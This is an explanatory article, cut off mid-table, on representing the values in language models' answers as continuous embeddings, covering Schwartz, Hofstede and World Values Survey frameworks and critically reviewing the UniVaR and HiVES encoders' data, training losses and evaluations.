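# Learning continuous embeddings of human values from language-model responses

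## Human values, embeddings and information: the basic concepts

A value embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a language model's answers, intended to summarize the values in those answers. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. When a user asks one whether to take a better job far from ageing parents, its answer has to favour some goals over others. Another model, or the same model in another language, may favour different goals. The embedding represents each answer as a point in a continuous space, so researchers can measure such differences as distances and compare models, languages or stages of training without reading thousands of answers.

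Researchers differ on what should determine the structure of the embedding space. *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models* (Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces UniVaR, an encoder trained on models' answers without labels for the values they express. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) introduces HiVES, whose embedding space follows categories from existing theories of values, duties and rights.

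### What psychologists mean by a value

*Psychology and Value* (Steinert, 2023) explains that most psychologists use "values" to mean the broad goals and principles that people consider important in life. Milton Rokeach, whose 1973 account shaped the field, defined a value as a lasting belief that one way of acting, or one end state of life, is preferable to its opposite. He listed 18 terminal values, which are ends such as self-respect and pleasure, and 18 instrumental values, which are ways of behaving such as politeness and courage. In his account, everyone holds all 36 values, but people rank them differently.

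Shalom Schwartz built on Rokeach's work. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) defines basic values as goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in the life of a person or group. The words "across situations" matter most for language models. A person who values security leans towards it both when choosing a job and when voting. One cautious answer from a chatbot is weak evidence of a value unless its answers to other questions show the same leaning.

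Schwartz's original theory arranges ten basic values in a circle, roughly in the order self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Benevolence concerns the welfare of people one meets often, while universalism concerns the welfare of everyone and of nature. Values close together on the circle are compatible. For example, security and tradition both favour order and a reluctance to change. Values far apart, such as tradition and hedonism, conflict. The ten values also fall into four broader groups, called openness to change, self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence.

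Schwartz always regarded the circle as a continuum, like a colour wheel, on which any division into named values is partly arbitrary. The 2012 revision divides it into 19 values, splitting self-direction, for instance, into independence of thought and independence of action. Data from 6,059 people in 10 countries supported the finer division and largely supported the predicted order around the circle.

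Geert Hofstede's six dimensions describe whole societies. *The 6D model of national culture*, a page on Hofstede's website, lists them as individualism (how far people feel independent of larger groups), power distance (how far the less powerful accept that power is unequal), masculinity (how far a society endorses force and separate emotional roles for men and women), uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. Countries receive scores from roughly 0 to 100 on each. The page describes such dimensions as "imagined, not 'out there'", and acknowledges that other studies can find more.

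The World Values Survey is a questionnaire study that has run since 1981 in over 120 countries, according to the Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey*. Its seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, reached 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories, according to GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed the survey's results into a map with two axes, described in the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023). The first axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and measures how large a part religious doctrine plays in a society. The second runs from survival to self-expression values and measures how free people are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives.

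Depending on the framework, values vary along two, six, ten or 19 dimensions. *ValueBench* (Ren, Ye and colleagues, 2024) collects 453 from 44 psychological questionnaires, including personality traits as well as values. Cahyawijaya and colleagues argue that the short lists are likely to give an incomplete picture of the values in language models, so they learn a space with many more dimensions. A low count alone is weak evidence for this, because it may only reflect a theory's purpose. Hofstede's six axes summarise differences between nations, and Schwartz's circle can be divided more finely. But a fixed list may also miss differences between models that nobody designing a questionnaire for humans had reason to look for.

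### Questions that draw out values

Psychologists often measure values by asking people to rate statements. Ren and colleagues found two problems with giving such statements to language models. Models trained to follow instructions tend to reply that, as an AI, they have no such traits, and a model's rating of a statement can contradict the advice it gives when a user asks about the same matter. Ren and colleagues therefore rephrased each statement as a question a user might really ask and let the models answer freely.

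A question is value-eliciting if its answer depends on what the answerer holds important. Cahyawijaya and colleagues give the examples of asking whether someone would put their own needs or the community's first, and whether they would work overtime to finish a project or delegate tasks to protect their free time. An arithmetic problem is not value-eliciting, because the answer depends on ability. Many questions fall in between. For example, a request for comments on a weak poem tests both literary judgement and how far the model favours frankness over kindness.

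Speaking of a model's values in this way does not imply that it feels or wants anything. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines values as a latent and stable structure of preferences that shows in a model's subjective judgements across contexts. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) defines a value more simply, as a function that takes a situation with two possible actions and returns one of them.

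### Embeddings, encoders and distance

A vector is a list of numbers, and an embedding is a vector that represents a piece of language. In the textbook chapter *Embeddings*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) trace the idea to 1957 work by Osgood and colleagues, which scored words on pleasantness, intensity of emotion and degree of control. On these scales, "heartbreak" is the point (2.5, 5.7, 3.6) and "courageous" is the point (8.0, 5.5, 7.4). Modern word embeddings have between 50 and 1,000 dimensions. Their values are learned automatically during training, and unlike Osgood's three scales, the individual dimensions have no clear interpretation. An encoder is the neural network that turns a text into an embedding.

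Cosine similarity is one of the two main ways researchers compare vectors. They multiply the two vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide the sum by the lengths of both vectors. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, each word has a vector of counts showing how often "pie", "data" and "computer" occur near it. The cosine similarity is 0.996 between "digital" and "information" and 0.018 between "cherry" and "information".

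Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. It can rank pairs of vectors differently from cosine similarity. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way, so their cosine similarity is 1, but they are 5 units apart. If every vector has length 1, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine, so both measures rank pairs from closest to farthest in the same order.

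An encoder's training determines which texts it places close together. A general-purpose encoder places texts with similar meanings near each other, but this similarity may not reflect the values they express. It may place answers for and against overtime close together because they share a topic and much of their vocabulary. It may also place two answers that both put duty first far apart because one concerns overtime and the other military service.

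### Why one model gives a cloud of points

One question and its answer give one point, which is a poor summary of a model. Cahyawijaya and colleagues observe that even a question as broad as the meaning of life touches only some kinds of value. Researchers therefore ask each source many questions, where a source is one model answering in one language, such as ChatGPT in Chinese. Each source then has a cloud of points.

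The points spread because the questions differ and because a model chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer the same question differently the next time. Zhang and colleagues put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and treat each model's values as a distribution, a "probability cloud", since a single average would discard the variation. In a smaller test, they had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 predict the emoji for each tweet five times, at a setting that keeps randomness low. More than half of the tweets got inconsistent answers. Choosing an emoji is closer to taste than to values, so this result suggests only that models' subjective answers in general may be inconsistent.

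A source's "value distribution" is this cloud of points, described by where the points lie and how densely. Its centre shows the average leaning of the answers, and its width shows how much they vary. A source that is moderate on every question and a source that swings between extremes can have the same centre.

### Learning by contrast

Researchers train encoders by contrast so that the distance between embeddings reflects differences in values. Jurafsky and Martin explain the principle with single words. Training moves the vectors of words that occur together in real text, such as "apricot" and "jam", closer together. It also pairs "apricot" with words drawn at random, such as "matrix", and moves those vectors apart. After enough repetitions, words that appear in similar contexts have nearby vectors. This requires no human labeling, because the matching pairs come from the text.

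When an encoder is trained on answers instead of words, a matched pair can be two sets of answers from one source or two texts with the same value label. The encoder does not receive a definition of a value in either case. Training strengthens whatever features matched texts share and mismatched texts lack. If one model opens most of its answers with the same polite phrase, that phrase will help to match them just as a shared value would. The choice of pairs therefore determines much of what the embedding space can represent.

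### Measuring information in bits

Information theory puts a number on how much an answer tells about values. Suppose that a model has one of two value profiles, community-first or self-first, and that both are equally likely. Entropy, written H, measures the uncertainty about the profile V:

H(V) = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

With two equally likely profiles the entropy is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. (Natural logarithms give the same quantity in nats, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats.)

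Now someone asks the model whose needs come first. Conditional entropy, H(V | A), is the uncertainty about the profile that remains, on average, for an observer who knows the answer A. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty:

I(V; A) = H(V) − H(V | A)

If each profile always produces its own answer, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the answer matches the profile nine times in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. A second, equally reliable question, with errors independent of those on the first, raises the total to 0.74 bits, which is why it helps to ask many questions.

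Answers also vary in ways that need not reflect values, such as length. If the model is again perfectly reliable but a coin toss decides whether each answer is long or short, content and length together have an entropy of 2 bits. Only 1 of those bits is about the profile, and a good value embedding would drop the other. The problem is harder if every community-first model happens to write long answers and every self-first model short ones, because length alone then carries 1 bit about the profile. Mutual information measures association whatever its cause, so on these answers it could not distinguish an encoder that responds to values from one that responds to length.

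### Closed models, mixed answers and two ways forward

Cahyawijaya and colleagues assume that a model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, combine factors that determine its values with factors that determine wording, syntax and style. In principle, one could separate the two inside the model, but many companies don't release their models' weights, and even with open weights, nobody has a general method for locating the factors that determine values.

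Open weights give researchers access to a model's activations (the numbers inside a network as it processes text), which can hold information about values that text embeddings miss. Liu and colleagues trained four open models on one value at a time, measured how this changed their behavior on other values, and tried to predict the changes from the similarity between vectors for the values. Similarities between the best vectors, which were computed from activations, had a correlation of 0.45 with the measured changes. For embeddings of the values' written descriptions, the correlation was 0.05. Each vector represents a single value, such as honesty, rather than a whole model, so the result is only indirectly relevant to maps that compare models. Still, it gives reason to doubt that an ordinary encoder's embedding of a value's description captures how a model applies that value.

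For closed models researchers have only the answers, and each answer mixes values with style, language and ability. UniVaR's designers let the answers shape the space, by matching answers from the same source, and accept axes without names. Kim and colleagues fix the structure in advance with theories such as Schwartz's. Without such a hierarchy, Kim and colleagues argue, models run distinct values together, fairness and equality for example. Their space is easier to read, and it depends on the theories and on correct labels. The choice between the two approaches turns on four questions:

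- Does closeness in the space mean shared values, or only that the same model produced both answers? The danger is greater where the training pairs come from sources than where they come from value labels.
- Can researchers remove the traces that wording, translation and individual models leave in a text, without removing values as well?
- If answers cluster by language, do the clusters correspond to human cultures? A space learned from answers has no human reference points of its own, while a theory brings categories that psychologists developed for people.
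- Are a model's answers steady enough, when the wording or the setting changes, to count as evidence of its values? Named axes make a change easier to describe, but they cannot make the answers steadier.

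## Learning the space from answers alone: how UniVaR is built

Cahyawijaya and colleagues, who designed UniVaR, doubt that anyone can list in advance which values a language model has absorbed. They use "values" broadly, to include the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, traditions such as Confucianism and Islam, laws such as Thailand's ban on insulting the monarchy, the etiquette of particular societies and professions, and the empathy that people want from a health assistant. Developers train some values into their models on purpose. Other differences may come from the opinions of the people who rate the models' answers, and from how much of this training developers do in each language. Surveys with a short, fixed list of dimensions may miss some of these differences.

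Learning the space from answers avoids this limit, at least in principle. Researchers had already used the same strategy to learn spaces for sentence meanings, facial identity and objects in photographs. The method does not depend on any one theory of values. If psychologists propose a new value, a team can write questions about it and retrain without redefining the axes. Because the method needs only answers, it works for ChatGPT, whose weights are secret, as well as for open models.

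### Values and everything else

Cahyawijaya and colleagues write their starting assumption as an equation:

θ = ϕ(ϑ_value, ϑ_other)

Here θ stands for all of a model's weights, ϑ_value for the factors that decide its values, and ϑ_other for factors unrelated to values, such as style and skill at arithmetic. Since nobody knows the function ϕ that combines the two, Cahyawijaya and colleagues instead look for an embedding Z that holds as much information as possible about ϑ_value and as little as possible about anything else. On their conference poster, they say a good embedding should leave out the model's architecture, grammatical differences between languages, and writing style.

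The clean split is an assumption, and some habits seem to fall on both sides. For example, a model might answer most dilemmas by listing considerations and leaving the decision to the user. This may be a house style or reflect a high regard for the user's freedom to choose, and the equation gives no rule for deciding which.

The team also treats each model as a separate source of values in each language, so ChatGPT in English and ChatGPT in Chinese count as two sources. They cite earlier findings that a model's answers change with the language of the prompt, and that prompts in a culture's main language tend to bring answers closer to that culture. In a footnote, they add that prompting in the main language does not guarantee an accurate picture of the culture, and that current models lean towards the English-speaking world.

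This choice does not fit the equation well. ChatGPT has the same weights whether a user writes in English or Chinese, so a single θ should give a single ϑ_value. Language-specific values make sense only as the values a model expresses in a language, not as a fixed part of its weights. The choice also assumes that a model's values differ between languages, which a researcher might want to test. If a model expresses the same values in French and German, training still rewards the encoder for telling the two apart, which it can do only by using something other than values.

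### From 87 values to 21,480 questions

The pipeline starts from 87 reference values, such as individualism versus collectivism. According to the paper's appendix, they come from the questionnaires of Rokeach, Schwartz and Hofstede, the World Values Survey, and ratings of political bias in American news outlets by the company AllSides.

For each value, the team asked GPT-4 for 50 short scenarios, written as an internet user might phrase them. The scenarios had to bring out "personal and regional variations" without naming any region or country. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral AI, then turned each scenario into a question about what the speaker should do. The question about working overtime or delegating tasks illustrates the contrast between performance orientation and humane orientation, roughly between rewarding results and rewarding care for people.

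The researchers started with 4,350 questions, 50 for each of 87 values, and rejected only 54 after checking them by hand. Some of the 4,296 they kept look like weak tests of values. One published sample asks how the reader copes when other people oppose their wishes, and a model can answer that with general advice about compromise that favours no particular value.

Mixtral also wrote four paraphrases of every question so that an answer would not depend on one choice of words. For example, it might reword the overtime question as a choice between staying late at the office and handing some work to a colleague. With the originals, this gives 4,296 × 5 = 21,480 questions.

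The choice of questions weakens UniVaR's claim to be independent of the surveys. Its questions come largely from Schwartz or Hofstede, even though its axes do not, and an encoder can't learn about a value that no question touches. None of the five sources is a catalogue of laws, etiquette or professional norms, although Cahyawijaya and colleagues count all of these as values. But the method does let a model answer in its own words. A reply to the overtime question may mention loyalty to colleagues, fear of dismissal or pride in good work, none of which a rating from 1 to 6 would record.

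GPT-4 was instructed to generate scenarios on which people and regions differ, so the questions should bring out contrasts well, but they are not a representative sample of the value questions that users ask. GPT-4 and Mixtral also wrote the questions in English. The overtime question assumes a job with projects, colleagues to delegate to and a boundary between work and free time, and translating it into Hindi or Arabic does not remove those assumptions.

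### Out of English and back again

The team next translated the questions into the languages that each model supports, using the 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB-200, an open translation model from Meta. They gave each model the bare question, in the prompt format that its developer recommends, and collected the answer. They then used NLLB-200 to translate every non-English question and answer into English, to stop the encoder from recognising a source simply by its language.

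In the team's illustration, LLaMA-2 answers the overtime question in English, ChatGLM in Chinese and Jais in Arabic. LLaMA-2's answer is to delegate to protect work-life balance. The other two answers are to work overtime, because finishing the task is part of one's responsibility. After translation, one of those two still chooses overtime, but the other is reversed and reads "I prefer to delegate tasks to ensure work-life balance".

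This is probably a mistake in the figure and not a real translation error, because LLaMA-2 and Jais weren't used in training and the example seems to be made up. But a real error like this, even in a single clause, could turn an answer that puts duty first into one that puts leisure first. The researchers describe a manual check of the questions but don't mention one for the translated answers.

Translation quality also varies by language. The paper reproduces NLLB-200's scores on chrF++, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one in its words and letter sequences. For translation into English, the scores are 68.1 from French, 56.2 from Chinese and 33.9 from Quechua. NLLB-200 translates each question out of English and back, so a question may come back more altered from Chinese than from French.

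### Counting the sources

Eight models supplied the training data, and the team held out seven others to test whether the encoder works on models absent from that data. The paper's appendix lists each model's languages.

| Training model | Languages | Unseen model | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral Instruct (8x7B) | 5 | JAIS Chat (30B) | 2 |
| Aya 101 (13B) | 12 | Yi Chat (34B) | 2 |
| SeaLLM (7B) | 4 | LLaMA-2 Chat (13B) | 16 |
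| BLOOMZ RLHF (7B) | 8 | Maral (7B) | 2 |
| ChatGLM-3 (6B) | 2 | Command-R | 10 |
| Nous Hermes Mixtral (8x7B) | 5 | Llama 3 (8B) | 16 |
| SOLAR Instruct | 1 | ChatGPT | 25 |
| Mistral Instruct (7B) | 5 | | |
| **Total** | **42** | **Total** | **73** |

The table lists 115 sources in total, but the paper's text gives 127. Removing Turkish, which appears under Aya but not in the paper's list of 25 languages, lowers the total to 114. The reported accuracy for random guessing, 0.78%, corresponds to about 128 equally likely sources, whereas 115 would give 0.87%, so the experiments seem to have used more sources than the table lists. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion, but anyone repeating the work would need to know which sources are missing.

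The figure of about 1 million question-answer pairs fits the training sources alone, since 42 sources answering 21,480 questions produce 902,160 pairs. The five wordings of the overtime question account for 210 of them. In their introduction, Cahyawijaya and colleagues attribute the million pairs to all 15 models and 25 languages, but 115 sources answering every question would have produced almost 2.5 million.

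The eight training models cover only 11 of the 25 languages, or 12 with Turkish. The other 14, among them Korean, Russian, Portuguese, Thai and Swahili, appear only in the tests. When UniVaR places Korean answers near Japanese ones, it is extrapolating to a language absent from its training data. Coverage is also uneven within the training set, since all eight models answer in English but only Aya answers in Japanese.

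Some of the training sources are closely related. Nous Hermes Mixtral is a retrained version of Mixtral, and Mistral Instruct comes from the same company. Together these three models make up 15 of the 42 sources, and training separates their answers as if each source had its own values. If two of these sources give nearly the same weight to values such as duty and leisure, the encoder can still lower its loss by finding other differences between their answers.

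The researchers gave priority to models whose developers had tuned them on human preferences, though ChatGLM-3 and Mistral Instruct lack this tuning. The table marks Llama 3 as tuned but links to Meta's base model, which has had no such tuning. For ChatGPT, the table links only to the chat website and gives no version. OpenAI has changed the model behind that website many times, so nobody can collect the same answers again.

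### Turning an ordinary encoder into a value encoder

The team started with Nomic Embed v1, an existing general-purpose text encoder from the company Nomic. It has 137 million parameters and produces embeddings with 768 dimensions. That number comes from Nomic's design and does not imply that there are 768 separate values.

Nomic had already trained this encoder in two contrastive stages, according to the model card of *UniVaR-lambda-5* from CAiRE, the UniVaR team's AI research centre at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The first stage used matched pairs of loosely related texts, such as a forum question and its answer or a news article and its summary. The second used pairs from labelled data, such as web searches and their results. Such pairs teach an encoder to group texts by subject, whatever values they express.

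UniVaR trains a Siamese network, which consists of two copies of an encoder with the same weights. Each copy encodes a different view, a set of question-answer pairs, from the same source. Training adjusts the shared weights to lower a contrastive loss, InfoNCE, which is low when each view's embedding is more similar to its partner's than to those of the other candidates in the batch.

Suppose one view contains ChatGLM's Chinese answers about overtime and about criticising a colleague who is going through a hard time, and the other contains its answers about sharing credit and about personal ambition. The subjects differ, so the encoder has to match the views using something else they share. If ChatGLM puts duty to the group first in all four answers, the encoder can use that, but it can also use any phrasing the answers have in common.

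Each batch contains 64 such pairs of views, but there are only 42 training sources, so some sources must appear more than once in every batch. The paper's formula counts every view except the designated partner as a mismatch, even one from the same source. The loss therefore pushes apart some views that the team assumes express the same values. A few such errors in each batch need not ruin the training, since most of the other views come from other sources.

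The number of question-answer pairs in a view varies at random between 1 and a maximum, λ. A view with many answers contains more information about the source, but the encoder also needs training on single answers because some uses provide only one. The researchers trained separate encoders with λ set to 1, 5, 20 and 80. (The appendix lists 10 instead of 20, but the released encoders match the main text.) The encoder with λ = 5 did best in their tests, and they use it as the default.

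Long views need an encoder that accepts long texts, which is why the team chose Nomic's. The configuration of CAiRE's *UniVaR-lambda-1* sets the limit at 8,192 tokens, a token being a word or part of a word. A view of 80 question-answer pairs therefore has room for about 100 tokens per pair, and many of the sample answers in the paper are about that long without the question. Some of the largest views may therefore have exceeded the limit. Cahyawijaya and colleagues suggest a different reason for the weaker results at high λ: an encoder trained on views of such varied size gets too little training on single answers.

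The training was small by the standards of language models. It took one pass through the data (one epoch) on four Nvidia A800 chips, with a learning rate that rose gradually to 0.00001 over the first 1,000 steps. A university group could repeat it, although collecting the answers again would take more work.

### Versions and released code

The paper went through four versions between April 2024 and March 2025, and Cahyawijaya and colleagues presented it at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, in April 2025. The project was considerably smaller in a version from the first half of 2024, for which they used 12 languages, a batch size of 48, views of at most five pairs and a single A800 chip. But they counted about 1.3 million question-answer pairs, more than in the published paper, apparently because they included the unseen models' answers.

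In the October 2024 version, the researchers wrote that the loss separates the views of different language models. In the published version, they wrote that it separates views with different "value IDs", their term for sources. Under the published wording, Aya's answers in English and in Japanese are a mismatch and the loss pushes them apart, whereas on a literal reading of the October wording they are not, because the same model wrote both. The published wording fits the rest of the method better, so the earlier one may have been loose. If the published wording is correct, the training rewards the encoder for separating the languages of a single model. Gaps between languages on a UniVaR map are then partly a product of the training, and their existence alone is weak evidence that the models' values differ.

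Cahyawijaya and colleagues have released the code for generating questions, training and evaluating the encoder, and extracting and plotting embeddings. They have also made the weights public, uploading CAiRE's *UniVaR-lambda-80* in June 2024 and releasing *UniVaR-lambda-20* and the encoders for the two smaller view sizes. The default, *UniVaR-lambda-5*, is a 547-megabyte file under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. Its model card could mislead newcomers because it is still the one Nomic wrote for its own encoder. The benchmark scores on it are Nomic's, and most of the sample code loads Nomic Embed instead of UniVaR.

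*High dimension representation of human values in LLMs* (Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also offers a visualiser that shows where a user's own model falls on the paper's map. This is useful because the paper's 15 models date from around 2023 and 2024, and their developers have since released several newer generations. A user can run a current model's answers through the old encoder without retraining it. But the encoder learned from eight models, most of them small by today's standards, and newer models may write in ways that none of the eight did. If a current model lands far from the others, the cause could be its values or its longer, better organised answers.

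## Fixing the axes with a theory of values

A UniVaR map can place a new model far from the others, but researchers cannot tell from the map which values account for the distance, because the individual numbers in a UniVaR vector have no fixed meaning. Training depends only on the similarities between vectors. Rotating the whole space does not change these similarities, so many different sets of axes would fit the training data equally well.

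Researchers who start from a theory of values want directions in the space to represent named values, such as security or fairness. The best argument for this is that claims about named values can be tested. Suppose a map shows that one chatbot gives more weight to security than another. A sceptic can read both chatbots' advice on jobs, travel and savings, or ask human judges which of them is more cautious. The sceptic can also instruct a chatbot to care less about safety and check whether its security score falls. If the map showed only that the two chatbots were some distance apart, the sceptic would have much less to check. Named values also allow comparisons with people, because psychologists have measured many of the same values in surveys.

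### Earlier attempts to score text on named values

In *Value FULCRA*, Yao, Yi and colleagues (2024) argued against the habit of defining an AI system's values as a list of risks, such as unfairness or breaches of privacy, because such lists are unclear and adapt poorly. They instead used Schwartz's basic values as axes and built a dataset of 20,000 language-model outputs, each with a vector showing how much it prioritises each value. Advice to work overtime, for example, might score high on achievement and low on hedonism, whereas a safety check would only pass or fail it. They also trained models using this space and reported better alignment with less data.

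*Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that can score free text on any list of values. GPT-3.5 Turbo first splits a text into "perceptions", short statements that each express one attitude, such as a belief that everyone deserves equal rights. A version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned for the task then classifies each perception as relevant or irrelevant to a value. A relevant perception's score is the probability that it supports the value minus the probability that it opposes it, so probabilities of 0.85 and 0.05 give a score of 0.80. A person's score on a value is the average score of all their relevant perceptions.

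The test used 200 statements about 50 values that the fine-tuned model had not been trained on. The model judged relevance correctly for 90.0% of the statements and the direction of support for 91.5%, compared with 79.8% and 87.5% for GPT-4 Turbo.

Ye and colleagues then scored 791 blogs and checked whether the results fitted Schwartz's circle. Related values mostly fell near each other, although the conservation group lay far from the other three. They also compared their scores with those of an older tool that counts value-related words. For the four broad groups of values, the two sets of scores had correlations of only 0.04 to 0.09, and with 791 blogs a correlation below about 0.07 is hard to tell from chance. Ye and colleagues point out that counting words leads to crude mistakes, such as treating any mention of money as a sign that the writer values power. Such mistakes may well explain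 the weak correlations, but they also mean that the comparison provides little evidence that the new method works.

### How HiVES gets its labels

HiVES is the embedding part of VALUEFLOW, which also includes a database of texts scored for how strongly they express values. Kim and colleagues built HiVES from four theories, arranging each as a tree with general categories at the top and specific ones below.

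| Theory | Categories | Distinct texts |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's basic values | 12 values, including humility and face (public image), with 13 sub-values | about 22,000 |
| Moral Foundations Theory, which traces morality to a few basic intuitions | 6 foundations, such as care and loyalty, with 26 virtues | about 68,000 |
| W. D. Ross's duties | 7 duties, such as keeping promises and repairing harm | about 30,000, shared with rights |
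| Karel Vasak's three generations of human rights | 7 domains, such as civil and economic rights | about 30,000, shared with duties |

The texts come from six existing datasets. Many are short descriptions of an act or opinion, such as "reporting a cheater in college", and most are not chatbot answers.

A panel of seven language models labels each text by working down the tree, with each model picking one category at every level. The researchers accept the leading category if at least five models choose it or if it leads by at least two votes. The first condition is redundant, because five votes out of seven always give a lead of at least three. A category can win with only three votes if four other categories get one each.

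If no category wins, the researchers ask again with a "Neutral" option added. If a majority chooses Neutral, the process ends and the text keeps only the labels it already has. Human adjudicators decide the remaining cases. They see the seven models' votes and are instructed to use them as evidence, so their decisions are not an independent check on the panel.

The models also judge whether the text supports or opposes the category. Without this direction label, "helping a neighbour" and "refusing to help a neighbour" would count as a match.

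### One text and its matches

Suppose one text in a training batch is "driving a sick neighbour to hospital". Its path runs from self-transcendence to benevolence to caring, and it supports all three. HiVES treats another text as a positive (a match) at a given level if both texts have the same path down to that level and the same direction.

| Other text in the batch | Path | Direction | Positive at |
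|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking for a friend who is ill | self-transcendence, benevolence, caring | supports | levels 1, 2 and 3 |
| Keeping a promise to help a friend move | self-transcendence, benevolence, dependability | supports | levels 1 and 2 |
| Giving money to flood victims abroad | self-transcendence, universalism | supports | level 1 |
| Ignoring a neighbour's call for help | self-transcendence, benevolence, caring | opposes | no level |
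| Buying a watch to impress colleagues | self-enhancement, power | supports | no level |

The training loss at level v is:

L_v = (1/|I|) Σ_i (1/|P_v(i)|) Σ_j −log [ exp(s_ij) / Σ_{a≠i} exp(s_ia) ]

Here I is the batch, i is a text in it, and P_v(i) is the set of that text's positives at level v, over which j runs. The similarity s_ij is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings divided by a constant, the temperature, which sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The fraction is large when i is more similar to its positive j than to the other texts in the batch, and this makes the loss small. The full hierarchical loss is the average over the V levels:

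L_hier = (1/V) Σ_v L_v

Averaging over levels gives closely related texts more weight. If the three positives in the table are the only ones in the batch, 61% of the hospital text's pull is towards the text about the ill friend, 28% towards the one about the promise and 11% towards the one about the flood victims. There is no pull towards the text about the ignored neighbour, which the loss treats as a mismatch, just like the one about the watch.

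Kim and colleagues started from Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, an open general-purpose encoder with about 0.6 billion parameters, more than four times as many as UniVaR. They trained it with the hierarchical loss for 450,000 steps of 64 texts each. The data contained about 120,000 distinct texts, so each appeared some 240 times on average. UniVaR's designers, by contrast, made a single pass through their data.

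### Tying the theories together

The hierarchical loss organises each theory separately, so it does not place Schwartz's benevolence near Ross's duty of beneficence. To connect the theories, Kim and colleagues created 274 cross-theory anchors, short sentences that serve as common reference points. They embedded all the texts with a larger Qwen encoder, grouped them into about 500 clusters and had GPT-4.1 summarise the most central texts of each cluster in one neutral sentence. They then removed small clusters, merged near-duplicates and had people review the borderline cases.

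They also wrote 407 plain-language values, duties and rights, such as "Loyalty to your employer" and "Right to own firearms". During another 50,000 training steps, each text has one matching anchor in each of two sets, which the researchers call individual and theory anchors. The loss pulls the text towards its own anchors and away from the others:

L = L_hier + 0.5 L_ind + 1.0 L_theory

L_ind and L_theory are InfoNCE losses, like UniVaR's, but they pair each text with an anchor instead of another set of answers from the same source.

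The cross-theory anchors are a weak point in a space meant to represent values. A general-purpose encoder formed the clusters, so they partly reflect subject matter. One anchor, "Considering ending a romantic relationship", describes a situation in which many values could matter. Another, "Sacrificing someone to save others", summarises a cluster that includes giving one's own life to save children and sacrificing teammates to win a game. This stage of training pulls these acts towards the same point, although most people would judge them very differently.

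In the finished space, some related values from different theories lie close together. Care in Moral Foundations Theory is near beneficence in Ross's theory, and respect for authority is near conformity and security in Schwartz's. HiVES represents each value as a direction rather than as its own coordinate. The researchers find this direction by averaging the embeddings of texts that support the value and subtracting the average for texts that oppose it. Anyone with labelled texts could use the same method to find named directions in a space learned without labels, such as UniVaR's. How well those directions separate the values would need to be tested.

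### The comparison with UniVaR

Kim and colleagues compared HiVES with UniVaR and with the original Qwen encoder on three measures:

- **Ranking accuracy** is the share of pairs that the encoder puts in the right order when it compares a text with closer and more distant relatives in the hierarchy.
- **Similarity correlation** measures how well the cosine similarity of two texts follows the number of levels they share, with half a point more for the same direction.
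- **Orthogonality** measures how close the directions of different values are to right angles. It is 1 minus the absolute cosine between two directions, so 1 means full separation.

HiVES beat both baselines by "over 20%" on ranking accuracy and "over 50%" on similarity correlation. Its value directions were also better separated for Schwartz's values and the moral foundations. Kim and colleagues show the scores in a bar chart, with no table of exact figures, and do not say whether the margins are percentage points or relative improvements.

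The test strongly favours HiVES, which was trained on the same kind of labels that the test uses to define a right answer. UniVaR's encoder was trained without value labels, on question-answer pairs grouped by source. A short phrase such as "reporting a cheater in college" is not a question-answer pair and has no source in that sense. In describing the measures, Kim and colleagues do not say whether they kept the test texts out of HiVES's training, which matters because each text appears hundreds of times.

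The original Qwen encoder is a more useful baseline than UniVaR. HiVES started from Qwen, so its improvement shows that training on the hierarchy changed the space as intended. HiVES's better performance than UniVaR mainly shows that an encoder trained without value labels does not reproduce this hierarchy on short texts. It does not show which encoder better captures differences between two chatbots' values.

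Two of the measures also fit the theory and the training loss poorly. The ranking measure rewards placing the ignored neighbour closer to the hospital text than the promise is, because it ranks opposite directions on the same sub-value as closer than different sub-values. The training loss, however, treats the promise as a match and the ignored neighbour as a mismatch, so HiVES scores lower on this measure when it does what its loss rewards.

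A high orthogonality score is no evidence that a space reproduces the conflicts and compatibilities in Schwartz's theory. If ten value directions were evenly spaced around a flat circle, as in a simple version of the theory, their average orthogonality would be only about 0.39, because neighbouring values would point in similar directions and opposing values in opposite ones. Well-separated directions may still be right for texts, because Schwartz's circle describes people's priorities, and a single text can support tradition without opposing hedonism.

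A fairer test would use answers that neither encoder had seen, from models whose values the researchers had changed on purpose. Kim and colleagues already have suitable answers from ten chatbots, which they instructed to value or reject particular things at four strengths. They could embed those answers with both encoders and check which embedding space better reflects the changes.

### Why rank texts instead of rating them

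Named values also need a scale, since a text can support benevolence weakly or strongly. Researchers often ask a language model to rate the text. Kim and colleagues tested this method by having several models rate 10,000 texts for each of Schwartz's values, from −10 for strong opposition to 10 for strong support. They compared these ratings with scores derived from rankings, in which a model only has to put texts in order.

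| Measure | Direct rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Sign flips between models (support against opposition) | 48% | 29% |
| Average gap between highest and lowest score for a text | 7.1 | 2.8 |
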